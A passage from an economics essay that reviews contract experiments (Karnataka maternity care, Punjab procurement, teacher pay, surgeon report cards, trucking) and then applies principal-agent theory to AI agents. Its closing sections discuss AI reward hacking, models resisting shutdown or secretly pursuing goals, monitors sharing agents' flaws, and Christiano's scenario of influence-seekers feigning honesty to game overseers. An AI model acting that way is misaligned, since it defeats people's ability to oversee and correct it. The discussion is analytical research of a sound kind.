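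The two contracts were designed to have the same maximum payment, but their similar health gains were a coincidence, because nobody knew beforehand how strongly haemorrhage rates would respond to money. The trial also tested only one rate of pay for each contract. If providers would have worked almost as hard for INR 400 a point as they did for INR 850, a less generous results contract would have achieved nearly the same gains for much less money. If they respond strongly to the rate, a cut would have led to more deaths. A trial with a single rate cannot distinguish these cases, although Mohanan and colleagues note that other experiments have found a significant response. Part of the higher payment may also have been needed to compensate providers for risk, as the one-task model predicts.

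Much of the money in the results contract paid for outcomes that the contract did not change. A provider whose patients had no haemorrhages would have earned INR 29,750 for that outcome, so at least INR 27,000 of the average payment came from the other three. Mohanan and colleagues had included pre-eclampsia and newborn deaths mainly to stop providers from neglecting them. Paying only for fewer haemorrhages would have cost less but recreated the multitask problem.

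Providers paid for results gave mothers significantly less advice about caring for their newborns, even though the contract rewarded newborn survival. Providers paid for following guidelines, who could earn money for the advice itself, did not cut back on it. Before the trial, about 35 percent of providers had picked newborn deaths as the hardest of the four outcomes to improve, and they generally blamed care at home. Three quarters considered haemorrhage the most important outcome to improve for their own patients. An agent has little reason to work for a reward it doesn't expect to earn, so including every outcome in the contract may not be enough to prevent neglect of some of them.

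### What it took to observe the process

These payments leave out the cost of finding out what the providers had done. Clinics in rural Karnataka kept no reliable records, and providers asked about their own performance would have had a reason to exaggerate. Even an honest doctor may not know the answer. In studies that measured blood loss, doctors' visual estimates were too low by about a third.

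Mohanan and colleagues therefore relied on mothers' reports. Before the trial, they sent nurses to watch 150 deliveries and record what the staff did, then asked the mothers about it within two weeks. They kept the questions that mothers had answered accurately. During the trial, interviewers visited 2,895 women, usually between one and three weeks after the birth, and covered 48 indicators of care. Providers did not know which questions would determine their pay. Mothers could not report on some important steps, because a woman in labour can't reliably tell whether the doctor washed their hands or which drug was in the syringe.

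The health results came from the same interviews. Researchers inferred a haemorrhage from the mother's description of her symptoms, so both contracts depended on what mothers remembered. Paying for results also gave providers a reason to send risky patients elsewhere or leave them off the patient list. The contracts therefore became void if a provider manipulated its list, and the team surveyed about 75 households around each clinic to look for missing cases. It found no sign of such manipulation. Patients of both paid groups were 6 to 9 percentage points more likely than control patients to be at risk of complications, perhaps because better care attracted high-risk patients.

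Providers paid to follow guidelines did not score measurably higher than the control group in any of the five areas of care they were paid for, yet their patients bled less. Mohanan and colleagues explain that each area combines many practices, only a few of which affect bleeding. This is plausible but leaves the cause of the improvement unclear. A principal who looked only at the process scores would have concluded that the contract had failed.

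### Removing the monitor in Punjab

Both contracts in Karnataka added a reward and left the provider in charge of the clinic. In many organisations, the agent also needs someone's permission to act. *The allocation of authority in organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) studied this with the government of Punjab, Pakistan, where procurement officers buy supplies for public offices and a separate monitor must approve their purchases. The experiment, which involved 600 officers in 26 districts, shifted authority from the monitors to some officers and offered some officers financial incentives for good purchasing.

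Autonomy alone lowered the prices officers paid by 9 percent without lowering the quality of what they bought. The effect was larger where the monitor tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. Performance pay had little effect overall and worked only where the monitor did not cause delays.

The second result supports Prendergast's claim that outcome pay is valuable because it lets the agent act on its own knowledge. An officer who knows where to find a bargain can't use that knowledge if approval arrives after the offer expires. The first result fits Prendergast's argument less well, because the officers used their freedom well without a bonus. His model would predict this only if their private interests rarely conflicted with getting a low price.

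In most models of process checking, the inspector is either the principal or a machine that finds the truth with some probability. A government's monitor is another agent, who loses nothing when a purchase is late but may get the blame when one looks improper, so inspection can waste more money than it saves.

VoxDev's *Autonomy*, a column on the trial, concludes that checking purchases in advance is probably doing more harm than good in many places. It suggests giving officers more autonomy and rigorously auditing their purchases afterward. This is an argument about when to check, and the trial gives no reason to think that officers would stay honest if nobody ever checked. Prices are also unusually easy to compare, so an auditor with none of the buyer's skill can tell that an office overpaid for its supplies.

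### Managers' judgement or test scores

A principal can also base pay on the overall judgement of someone who knows the work well. *Subjective versus Objective Incentives and Teacher Productivity* (Andrabi and Brown, 2022) compared this with paying for a measured result in an 18-month experiment at 234 private schools in Pakistan. In the control schools, every teacher received a 5 percent raise. In the others, raises ranged from zero to 10 percent according to the teacher's rank within the school. Some of these schools ranked teachers by a manager's rating, and others by how much their students improved on tests compared with students who started at the same level. Both systems gave the same raise for each rank and differed only in how they ranked teachers.

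The managers were mostly principals and vice-principals. They could judge teachers however they liked, but had to give each teacher between four and ten criteria. These covered both outcomes, such as better spoken English, and process, such as helping to plan an after-school event.

Paying teachers for test scores and paying them based on managers' ratings both raised students' test scores by 0.09 standard deviations, about the usual effect of performance pay for teachers. But students whose teachers were paid for test scores reported less love of learning and were more likely to want to change schools. Students' social and emotional development improved slightly when pay depended on managers' ratings.

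Recordings of 6,800 hours of lessons suggest why. In schools that based teachers' pay on test scores, class time spent on test preparation rose five-fold, and teachers used more harsh discipline, such as yelling. Teachers whose pay depended on managers' ratings gave more attention to the needs of individual students. The changes under test-based pay are close to what Holmstrom and Milgrom say its opponents feared. Andrabi and Brown describe the findings as the first evidence that such pay harms students' development outside academic subjects.

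The teachers also considered managers' ratings less noisy than test scores, because so much besides their own effort affects a score. An economist might have expected the opposite, since a test is objective and a rating is an opinion. Andrabi and Brown estimate that test scores fell by 0.2 standard deviations when the contract seemed one standard deviation noisier to teachers. This estimate needs more assumptions than the main results, because it compares managers whom teachers considered accurate with managers whom they didn't, and the researchers could not assign accuracy at random.

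The effect of ratings depended on how good the manager was. Ratings by the worst fifth of managers had no detectable effect on performance, much as the audit models predict when the detection rate is low. Ratings could also distort teaching. Teachers put more effort into administrative tasks, which their managers were likely to value. If managers had set goals focused on test scores before the trial, linking pay to the managers' ratings harmed students' wider development, as paying teachers for test scores did.

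### A market where buyers could see the treatment

Many buyers of expert services can see only which service they received, unlike a head teacher, who can usually tell whether a lesson is any good by watching it. Dulleck et al. studied such buyers in a laboratory market where 936 students played buyers and sellers for 16 rounds.

In each round, a seller posted prices for a minor treatment, which cost the seller 2 points to provide, and a major one, which cost 6. Each buyer was equally likely to need either one. The major treatment always worked, but the minor one failed for buyers who needed the major one. A treatment that worked was worth 10 points to the buyer. If the buyer declined to trade, the buyer and seller each received 1.6 points.

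Some versions imposed liability, which required the seller to provide a treatment that worked, and others imposed verifiability, which required the seller to charge for the treatment actually given. Credence-goods theory predicts that trade will collapse if buyers have neither protection and that either one alone will produce the best possible result. The table covers the versions in which each buyer faced one anonymous seller.

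| Protection | Buyers who traded | Share of possible gains achieved | Buyers needing the major treatment who got the minor one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 45% | 18% | 53% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 16% | 60% |
| Liability | 82% | 84% | 0% |
| Both | 82% | 81% | 0% |

The prediction for liability was roughly right, but verifiability had no effect. Verifiability works only if the seller earns the same profit from both treatments, and sellers chose prices that did this, such as 6 and 10 points, only about 4 percent of the time. The most common prices were 6 and 8, which would have split the gains equally between an honest seller and the buyer. At those prices the seller made 4 points on the minor treatment and only 2 on the major one, so a seller could gain 2 points by providing the minor treatment to a buyer who needed the major one.

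Under verifiability, sellers whose prices earned them the same profit on either treatment still gave the major treatment to 40 percent of buyers who needed only the minor one. Dulleck et al. suggest that some sellers disliked earning less than their customers. At prices of 4 and 8, a seller makes 2 points on either treatment. A buyer who needs the minor treatment gains 6 points from getting it but only 2 from getting the major one, so an envious seller can equalize their earnings without giving up any profit. Even slight envy is enough to break the theory's assumption that an expert with nothing to gain from cheating will do the right thing.

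Other sellers were more honest than the theory predicts. With neither protection, 27 percent of them provided the right treatment throughout, which helped keep the market from collapsing. Without liability, buyers still earned only about 1 point a round on average, less than the 1.6 they could have earned by refusing every offer.

Letting buyers choose among competing sellers cut prices and increased trade. Under verifiability, competition raised the achieved share of possible gains from 16 to 34 percent, and letting buyers also recognise sellers from earlier rounds raised it to 46 percent. Even 46 percent was far below the share achieved under liability alone. A buyer who needs only the minor treatment never finds out whether the seller would have cheated, which makes a reputation hard to build.

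Liability in this experiment was much stronger than in any real contract, because the rules made failure impossible. A real client can at best demand compensation afterwards. Dulleck et al. point out that a court may be unable to confirm that a patient is still in pain, and that the patient's own behaviour may have caused the bad result. The sellers also received a perfect diagnosis for free. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence that paying for results works than that seeing an expert's actions is of little use to someone who cannot judge them.

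### Conditions the experiments did not vary

Random assignment makes the comparison between contracts fair, but it keeps experts from choosing a contract that suits them, as they do in practice. Brown and Andrabi (2020), in *Inducing Positive Sorting through Performance Pay*, studied 7,000 teachers in 243 private schools in Pakistan and found that the more effective teachers preferred performance pay and moved towards schools that offered it. A trial that holds the staff fixed does not measure this benefit, or the opposite danger in Foster and Young's model, in which pay for results attracts people who can only imitate skill.

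In every experiment, the principal's side knew what good work looked like. The Karnataka team could pay for process because the World Health Organization had written down what a good delivery involves. School managers had taught or supervised teachers, and the laboratory's software recorded which treatment each buyer needed. Mohanan, Miller and colleagues (2016) note in *Input-based versus Output-based Incentive Contracts in Health Care* that paying for process is the best choice when the principal knows how productive each input is and can verify its use, but that paying for results may be better when inputs are hard to verify and the principal lacks local knowledge. Karnataka was close to the first situation, at least for haemorrhage, so the success of the guidelines contract there is weak evidence about work for which nobody can write guidelines.

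The stakes were also limited. Providers in Karnataka could not lose money, teachers competed over raises of at most 10 percent, and the students in the laboratory earned an average of 14 euros. None of these agents could profit much from an elaborate deception or risk losses larger than they could pay. An agent like Oz, whose results look excellent until a rare disaster, could have gone unnoticed in an 18-month trial.

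The agents also did not know vastly more than everyone else. Advanced obstetric training in India typically takes two or three years after medical school, and other specialists can follow what a trained obstetrician does and explain why. The Karnataka trial measured how much difference this training made under each contract. It gives no estimate for an agent whose methods no available specialist understands, as could happen with an AI system more capable than any person in its field.

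## What observed contracts show about buyers of expert work

Researchers chose the contracts in the experiments, but buyers and experts normally choose their own. Their choices are evidence of what each kind of checking is worth to them.

### Risk and performance pay

The one-task model predicts that an agent's share of output will be smaller where luck matters more. Prendergast (2002) surveys studies that looked for this pattern. The table counts them by whether they found a statistically significant relationship between risk and the strength of incentives.

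| Whose contracts | Weaker incentives with more risk | Stronger incentives with more risk | No clear relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Sharecroppers | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Franchisees and similar outlets | 0 | 3 | 2 |

A sharecropper farms someone else's land and keeps part of the crop. A franchisee's income depends heavily on how the outlet performs, while the manager of a company-owned outlet depends less on performance pay. None of the eight studies of sharecroppers and franchisees found the weaker incentives that the principal-agent model predicts for riskier settings. Publication bias may even make the model look better supported than it is, since results that confirm a standard theory can be easier to publish.

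Prendergast's explanation is that the studies left out delegation, which is more common in uncertain settings and brings performance pay with it. Lafontaine's 1992 study of franchising supports this. Companies were more likely to franchise in sectors with a higher risk of bankruptcy, but risk had no statistically clear relationship with the royalty rate franchisees paid. So risk seems to affect the decision to delegate more than the terms of the contract.

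Rice and tobacco farming in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh show a similar pattern. Tobacco farmers were more likely than rice farmers to pay a fixed rent and keep the whole crop, although tobacco yields are much more uncertain and the one-task model therefore implies that tobacco farmers should share the risk with their landlords. C. H. Hanumantha Rao, who studied them in 1971, thought the reason was that tobacco farmers had more decisions to make. Rice farmers had little use for judgement about prices, because land that suits rice is typically unsuitable for other crops. A 10 percent rise in the relative price of rice increased the area planted by less than 1 percent.

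Executives fit this account less well. Prendergast suggests that boards rarely constrain chief executives, so delegation varies little between companies. That could explain why riskier companies don't consistently offer stronger incentives. But in that case, the ordinary trade-off between risk and incentives should show up clearly, with riskier companies offering weaker incentives, and only three of the eleven studies found this.

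The findings on how hard outlets are to monitor are more consistent. Eight studies found that companies franchise more when an outlet is hard to check on because it is far from headquarters, is in a thinly populated area or has no other outlet of the same chain nearby.

### When watching truck drivers became cheaper

Trucking companies once had the same difficulty checking drivers' work from a distance. They knew whether a truck had arrived on time but little about how the driver had treated it. On a long haul, a driver could speed, which wears out the truck, and use the time saved for a longer break.

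One remedy was for drivers to own their trucks and bear the cost of wear. Ownership rewards drivers for an outcome, the truck's remaining value, without anyone inspecting their driving. But dispatchers often arrange the return load while the truck is already on the road, and an owner who dislikes the load can refuse it and drive away, so the two sides have to bargain.

On-board computers let trucking companies monitor how their trucks were driven. A trip recorder, which cost about $500, logged speed, acceleration and fuel use. More expensive computers also reported the truck's location and carried messages between driver and dispatcher. Baker and Hubbard, in *Contractibility and Asset Ownership* (2004), studied how truck ownership changed as these devices spread. Hardly any trucks had them in 1987. By 1992, they were in almost 35 percent of the trucks that company drivers used for hauls of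 500 miles or more. Over the same five years, the share of tractor-trailers driven by their owners fell from 14.6 to 10.1 percent.

The two trends might have been unrelated, so Baker and Hubbard sorted about 54,500 trucks from government survey data into narrow groups, such as California trucks hauling food long distances in refrigerated trailers. They then checked whether driver ownership had fallen most in the groups where computers had spread most. Comparing changes within groups removes the effect of any lasting differences between the groups. The results implied that computers accounted for slightly more than a quarter of the decline in driver ownership.

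Another factor could still have encouraged both computers and company drivers in the same groups, so Baker and Hubbard used only the differences in computer adoption that came from the type of cargo. A carrier of dangerous chemicals, for example, may install computers to satisfy its insurer. But once the truck has unloaded, the bargaining over a return load is the same whatever it was carrying. If cargo affected changes in driver ownership only through the computers, the computers accounted for about half of the decline.

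The effect was clearest on long hauls, where drivers have the most room to speed and rest. On short hauls the estimate had the opposite sign, which Baker and Hubbard attribute to a bias from grouping the trucks. A simpler statistical method showed no significant effect across all the groups, but nearly half of the groups had no owner-drivers in either year and so could not show a decline.

Fuel use gives some evidence that the computers changed how people drove. On long hauls, trucks with trip recorders got 0.29 more miles per gallon than trucks without computers when company drivers drove them, but only 0.13 more when their owners did. Mechanics can use the data to maintain both company-driven and owner-driven trucks, so Baker and Hubbard attribute the 0.16 difference to better driving, worth about $620 a year per truck. The difference is significant only at the 10 percent level. Company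 drivers without computers also got about the same mileage on long hauls as owners did, which is surprising if drivers treat other people's trucks badly, perhaps because carriers left computers out of trucks whose drivers they already trusted.

Cheaper monitoring of how drivers drove replaced only one of their outcome incentives, ownership of the truck. Drivers on intercity hauls are generally paid by the mile or by a share of the revenue, whether or not they own the truck. The carriers also knew that a good record showed a steady, moderate speed. Baker and Hubbard suggest that better monitoring by insurers is similarly turning independent doctors into employees, but they give no data on this, and a doctor's decisions are much harder to judge than a truck's speed.

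Better information can also change contracts by making work easier to plan. Baker and Hubbard's *Make Versus Buy in Trucking* (2003) found that the monitoring features of on-board computers led companies that ship goods to use their own trucks more, while the scheduling features led them to use outside carriers more.

### Publishing surgeons' death rates

In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery, and in 1992 it added rates for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania published both from November 1992. Both states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, but only using what was in the records. For example, a database may record only that a patient has diabetes, while the surgeon can see how severe it is. The expertise that makes a surgeon worth hiring therefore also helps the surgeon turn away patients who are riskier than their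 records indicate.

Surgeons have reasons to avoid very sick patients even if the records are complete. A weak surgeon may do almost as well as a strong one with healthy patients but much worse with sick ones, and can hide the difference by treating mostly healthy patients. Each surgeon also performs so few operations that two or three unlucky deaths can ruin their ranking, and outcomes are hardest to predict for very sick patients.

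*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly patients in the two states with those in the rest of the country between 1987 and 1994. Studying only bypass patients would have been misleading because surgeons choose whom to operate on, so the study also followed everyone admitted with a heart attack. Because heart attacks are emergencies, these patients are almost always admitted to the first hospital they reach. The study used patients' hospital use in the previous year to measure how ill they were beforehand.

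After New York and Pennsylvania began publishing report cards, their bypass patients were 4 to 5 percent less ill than the trend elsewhere would have predicted, while their heart-attack patients were not. Surgeons performed more bypasses, but all of the increase went to heart-attack patients who had not been in hospital the year before. The sicker patients, who had been in hospital, had more repeat heart attacks, and the share of them readmitted with heart failure within a year rose by about 2 percentage points. The average readmission rate for heart failure among all heart-attack patients in 1994 was 9.4 percent. Deaths among the sicker patients rose significantly under one assumption about when the report cards took effect, but not under another.

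The one-year death rate among patients who had bypass surgery fell by about 1 percentage point. Dranove and colleagues attribute the fall to which patients were chosen for surgery, whereas earlier research had treated such a fall as proof of better care.

The published rate can improve while more people die. Suppose 500 healthier patients each have a 4 percent chance of dying with surgery and 5 percent without it. Another 500 sicker patients each have a 12 percent chance with surgery and 20 percent without it, but the records don't show which group a patient is in. Surgeons perform 600 operations and shift 100 of them from sicker to healthier patients.

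| | Operations on healthier patients | Operations on sicker patients | Published death rate | Deaths among all 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before publication | 300 | 300 | 8.0% | 98 |
| After publication | 400 | 200 | 6.7% | 105 |

A drop in bypass surgery was probably not the main cause of the harm in New York and Pennsylvania. In the main estimates, sicker patients had about as many bypasses as before, and they had fewer only in a comparison with neighbouring states. The evidence is clearer that they received less angioplasty, an alternative way to open blocked arteries. Dranove and colleagues think hospitals became more cautious about all invasive procedures for these patients.

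Publication also had a benefit. Teaching hospitals, the study's stand-in for high quality, began treating a sicker mix of heart-attack patients, which would be consistent with the patients who had most to gain finding the best hospitals. The study covers at most four years, too short a time for weak surgeons to leave the field or for others to improve much. Dranove and colleagues suggest publishing results for everyone with an illness instead of everyone who has an operation, since hospitals have less control over who falls ill. Keeping report cards secret would weaken the incentive to select patients, but Healthcare Economist's *Do Surgeons Strategically Select Patients to Improve Scores* (2012) concludes that report cards improve quality only when the public can see them.

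### Why complex buildings move away from a fixed price

Under a fixed-price contract, a builder receives an agreed sum for a specified building and keeps whatever it saves on costs. Under a cost-plus contract, the buyer reimburses the builder's costs and adds a fee. *Incentives versus Transaction Costs* (Bajari and Tadelis, 2001) shows that buyers should prefer cost-plus contracts for more complex projects. A fixed price encourages the builder to save money, but if the plans turn out to be wrong, the two sides must renegotiate.

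Let S be the amount that a fixed price saves in construction costs, L the extra loss from haggling when the plans fail, and τ the chance that the plans cover everything that comes up. The fixed price is better when

S > (1 − τ)·L

Suppose S is $1 million and L is $4 million, so the two contracts break even at a 25 percent chance of failure. For a warehouse whose plans have a 10 percent chance of failing, the expected loss from haggling is $400,000, and the fixed price is better by $600,000. For a research hospital whose plans have a 50 percent chance of failing, the expected loss is $2 million, and cost-plus is better by $1 million. The hospital could pay its architects for more detailed plans, but in the model each further reduction in risk costs more when the project is complex. Buyers of complex buildings therefore leave more gaps in their plans.

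Haggling over contract changes can be expensive. Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis, in *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, estimate that adapting highway paving contracts costs an average of about 10 percent of the winning bid. *Auctions versus negotiations* cites their later estimate that each dollar of change costs between 55 cents and about two dollars to renegotiate.

*Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement* (Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis, 2003) examines how private buyers in Northern California chose builders for non-residential projects between 1995 and 2000. The buyers negotiated directly with one builder for 44 percent of projects, held open auctions for 18 percent, and held invitation-only auctions for most of the rest. They were more likely to negotiate when a project was more expensive, covered more floor space or needed more kinds of work, but this pattern was no longer statistically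 significant in the smallest sample, where the analysis also controlled for the buyer's size.

This supports the model indirectly, because the data don't include the form of each contract or how the project turned out. Bajari and colleagues rely on industry sources who say that negotiated contracts are mostly cost-plus and that auctioned ones almost always have a fixed price.

Buyers may also negotiate to learn from the builder before settling the plans. An auction discourages builders from sharing what they know. If a bidder spots a flaw and expects to make $1 million in profit when the buyer has to correct it, it can underbid its rivals and not mention the flaw. The data cannot separate this motive from the wish to avoid haggling, and Bajari and colleagues believe both matter.

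These contracts can be reconciled with Prendergast's model, in which more complex jobs favour paying for results, because the two reward different results. Prendergast's agent gains by finding a better project, whereas a builder on a fixed price gains only by spending less on the building in the plans. If the builder realises halfway through that the hospital needs wider corridors, it has no reason to provide them without more money, because the benefit goes to the hospital. A fixed price therefore encourages the builder to use what it knows about cutting costs, but not what it knows about improving the design.

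Prendergast's argument also depends on having a good overall measure of output. Profit is such a measure for a restaurant, but it is hard to measure how well a new hospital suits its doctors. Under a cost-plus contract, the buyer keeps the value of the building and any savings, and pays according to the builder's inputs, the combination that Khalil and Lawarree recommend. The buyer still needs someone who can judge the work, and typically hires the architects to monitor construction.

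It is less clear which contract works best for the largest projects. Strong incentives make costs and completion dates more predictable, but Makovšek and Bridge, in *Procurement Choices and Infrastructure Costs*, consider the implications of using them in major projects still unclear.

### Contracts, tasks and agents chosen together

Another possible explanation for the farming results is that bolder farmers choose riskier crops. In the one-task model with C″ = 1, the best share is 1/(1 + rσ²), so any given farmer should keep a smaller share of a riskier crop. Suppose a safe crop has a variance of 1 and a risky one has a variance of 4. A cautious farmer (r = 1) should keep 50 percent of the safe crop or 20 percent of the risky one, while a bold farmer (r = 0.1) should keep 91 percent of the safe crop or 71 percent of the risky one. If the cautious farmer grows the safe crop and the bold one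 grows the risky crop, a researcher will see shares of 50 and 71 percent and wrongly conclude that risk strengthens incentives.

Daniel Ackerberg and Maristella Botticini found signs of such matching. Once they allowed for it, wealthier farmers, who can better withstand a bad harvest, were more likely to rent their land for a fixed sum, as the usual theory of risk predicts. Leaving out differences between farmers could produce the same pattern in the contracts as leaving out differences between tasks, which is Prendergast's explanation.

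The trucking and surgery studies avoid some of this by using a change from outside the contract, a new device in one case and a new state policy in the other. But carriers still decided which trucks to equip, and the two states decided to publish. Both results therefore rely on the assumption that the equipped trucks and the publishing states would otherwise have followed the same trend as the rest. Dranove and colleagues tested this by comparing the two states with only three of their neighbours. The harm to sicker patients remained, but the rise in hospital spending they had found nationally was no longer significant.

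A common contract is also not necessarily a good one. Public agencies in Northern California used competitive bidding for 97 percent of their building projects, because the law strongly favours it. Bajari and colleagues suspect that competitive bidding wastes money on complex projects.

None of these studies measured how well the buyer could judge the expert's methods. The franchising studies come closest, but they measure how hard it is to visit an outlet, and a head office that rarely visits a restaurant can still recognize a clean kitchen. They show that buyers switch to paying for results when outlets are hard to visit, but they don't show whether buyers do the same when they can't understand what they see.

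## Which assumptions about human agents hold for AI

A company that uses an AI agent is the principal in two relationships. It pays the model's developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, for access, and it also directs the model. The theory of human agents fits the company's relationship with the developer well, but it only partly fits the relationship with the model.

### The provider and the model

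A provider wants money, can sign a contract, and can be sued. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, accordingly analyse liability for the delegated use of AI agents as a principal-agent problem. Providers also face ordinary moral hazard. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) points out that charging by the token (a word or part of a word) rewards a provider for long-winded answers, while charging a flat subscription lets it save money by lowering quality. The customer often can't see which model handled a request, so a provider could use a cheap model to summarise medical records and keep the savings. The paper proposes paying providers for results.

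A model's own equivalent of pay is its training reward, a number that the training process computes for each attempt and uses to make similar attempts more or less likely. The developer sets this reward for every copy at once, and it normally stops when training ends. A customer who only writes instructions has no control over it.

Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen treat an AI agent as maximizing the user's payment minus the cost of computing, and acknowledge that this partly conflates the agent with its provider. They argue that the agent may have the provider's motives by design, or may have absorbed them in training. Their evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which got worse at complex engineering tasks. Its creator, Boris Cherny, attributed the decline to two design changes: letting the model decide how long to think and setting its default effort to medium. Both changes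 saved computing but gave customers worse results, much as the theory predicts for a provider whose effort is hard to see. But Anthropic chose those settings, so the episode is better evidence about the provider's motives than about the model's.

The table takes seven common assumptions about human agents and compares how far each holds in the two relationships.

| Assumption | Provider paid by a customer | Model directed by a developer or user | Effect on the choice |
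|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes risk to its own pay | Weakly | No | Outcome pay is cheaper |
| Earns a wage and bears the cost of effort | Yes | Only if training imposes a cost | Outcome reward needs no rent |
| Fears penalties | Yes, up to what it owns | Unreliably | Inspection deters less |
| Cares about its reputation | Yes | Not by default | Each new version needs checking |
| Competes with other agents | Depends on the market | Copies have the same owner | Unclear |
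| Has fixed preferences | Roughly | No | Less need for incentives, but bad measures do more harm |
| Makes errors independently | Not if rivals use the same model | No | Process checking is worth more, but copies make poor inspectors |

### Risk, pay and effort

In the one-task model, performance pay is expensive because the principal must compensate the agent for the risk that bad luck will lower its pay. A large AI provider can average out its luck over thousands of customers, and an AI model has no income to fluctuate, so the principal doesn't have to pay either one a risk premium. Noisy results still slow training, because the developer needs more attempts to tell good methods from lucky ones.

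Models do show a kind of risk aversion with other people's money. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, gave twelve models pairs of investment portfolios, each described by its expected return μ and standard deviation σ in percent, and made them answer with a single letter. They then fitted each model's choices to the score

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where a higher β means more aversion to risk. All twelve models were risk averse, with β ranging from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 (8B) to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 (8B). Suppose one portfolio returns 5 percent with a standard deviation of 10, and another returns 12 percent with a standard deviation of 30. Their scores are 4.6 and 8.8 with Qwen's β, but 3.6 and 0.1 with Ministral's, so the two models should favour opposite portfolios. A client who says nothing about risk has left that decision to whichever model it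 happens to use.

This resembles the favourite project in Prendergast's model, a taste that the principal did not choose and may not know about. The taste is also somewhat inconsistent. In Buchanan and Foster's tests, adding a third portfolio that was plainly worse than one of the original two changed how strongly models preferred one of those two. However, *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) finds consistency in some models, using tasks in navigation, medical triage and investment.

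Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that performance pay would work on AI agents, because it relies on self-interest, which they arguably lack. Developers could build in a concern for money, but this would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to control. Even without pay, a model's goals can conflict with its principal's. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies the theory to models that secretly pursue their own goals, since these models have information their principals lack and different aims.

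Training rewards also avoid agency rents, such as the $30,000 that limited liability gave the careful contractor. A developer can offer a model any reward because the reward is only a number. AI therefore removes much of the expense of paying for outcomes, but it does not make the outcome measure more complete. The multitask problem remains, for instance when a model must divide a limited budget of tokens between a measured task and an unmeasured one.

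Kolt adds that harm from AI agents often comes from a lack of competence rather than bad motives. A customer service agent that misstates a company's policy in an unfamiliar situation may have nothing to gain from the mistake. Checking the agent's answers would help in that case, but offering it a bonus would not.

### Penalties and reputation

Audits work on people largely because they fear punishment. Fines and prison would not obviously deter a model, as Kolt points out, and a model designed to value its freedom might resist being shut down. Deterrence also requires an agent that weighs a penalty by its size and likelihood, and tests of how models respond to threats are not encouraging. In preliminary experiments for *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), some models seemed never to give in to threats, while even strong models often gave in to pointless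 threats as readily as to ordinary ones.

In the audit example, a $10,000 audit paid off for the publisher only by deterring guesswork that cost it $3,000 per book. An audit can't deter an AI translator that guesses at hard passages whether or not anyone audits it. But the translator's copies will probably all guess in the same way. Suppose the publisher plans 100 books and audits the first. If the audit finds the guesswork and the publisher switches to a careful translator, it saves $3,000 on each of the other 99 books, or $297,000. Even with a 50 percent chance of detecting the guesswork, the audit is worth about $148,500. Auditing an AI agent can thus be an excellent investment even if it deters nothing, provided that someone can act on the findings.

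A provider cares about its reputation, but a model's track record goes out of date more easily than a surgeon's. The provider can keep a product's name while replacing the model or changing its settings, as Anthropic did when it changed Claude Code's effort level. Past results are then evidence about a system the buyer no longer uses.

### Competition, preferences and shared errors

Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, expect complex tasks to raise the rents that AI agents could earn, because such tasks are harder to monitor. But AI is easy to copy, and competition between many similar agents could lower rents. In the comments, Wei Dai asked why competition would leave any rent, since agents could keep underbidding each other. Carlier and Davidson answered that competition would have to be close to perfect to eliminate rents.

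Limited liability more directly explains why competition may not remove the contractor's rent. Suppose a rival offers to do the job for a bonus of $30,000 instead of $50,000. Taking care raises its chance of earning the bonus by 20 percentage points, which is worth $6,000 at the lower bonus, but care costs $10,000. The rival will therefore be careless, so a sensible client will refuse the cheaper offer. Competition can remove the rent only if bidders have money to put at stake, as large providers do.

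Competition among providers could also determine whether customers can pay for results. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen think customers may keep paying for computing if providers compete mainly on performance. If a few firms come to dominate, only the largest customers may be able to negotiate prices based on results. In a third scenario, such prices spread because customers like them.

Economists usually take an agent's preferences as given, but developers can change a model's. Buchanan and Foster trained a small model, Llama 3.1 (8B), towards two levels of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched each target. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) found that further training changed risk preferences more reliably than instructions or examples in the prompt. If a developer could remove every private preference this way, the principal in Prendergast's model could let the agent choose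 freely without paying for results.

The same flexibility makes a bad measure more dangerous. A bonus for speed changes how a surgeon works only while the bonus lasts, but training a model for speed changes the model itself, which may then rush other tasks where nobody asked for speed. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current AIs routinely take unintended actions to score well.

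The last assumption is that a principal's agents won't all fail together. Otherwise the principal can't average out its risks. Suppose 100 agents each have a 1 percent chance of a serious failure. If their errors are independent, the principal can expect about one failure. If all 100 are copies with the same flaw, there may be a 1 percent chance that they all fail. The average loss is the same, but 100 failures at once could ruin the principal.

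A second opinion also helps less when both reviewers make the same mistakes. Hiring a second amateur reader raised the publisher's detection rate from 30 to 51 percent only because the two readers' mistakes were unrelated. Two copies of one model that miss the same errors would still catch 30 percent, at twice the price. Kolt considers AI monitors promising but warns that they are open to the same risks as the agents they monitor.

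### Do smarter agents cost their principals more?

Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether principal-agent theory offers any reassurance as agents become more capable than people. The dispute began with Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019). In the first part of its scenario, trial and error makes AI extremely good at achieving goals that are easy to measure, such as reducing reported crime rather than actual crime. People correct the measures as problems appear, until the whole system becomes too complex for them to understand.

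The second part concerns systems that seek influence, which would do well in training because a good score is a way to gain influence. If overseers give more responsibility to systems that seem honest, then seeming honest becomes the best strategy for an influence-seeker, and the same applies to any other standard. Suppressing these systems requires overseers who understand more than the systems do. Once people no longer do, the overseers must be automated, and they are then subject to the same pressures. Christiano does not know how common influence-seeking would be. Training changes systems gradually, so it might produce one that does roughly the right thing before any is sophisticated enough to game the test.

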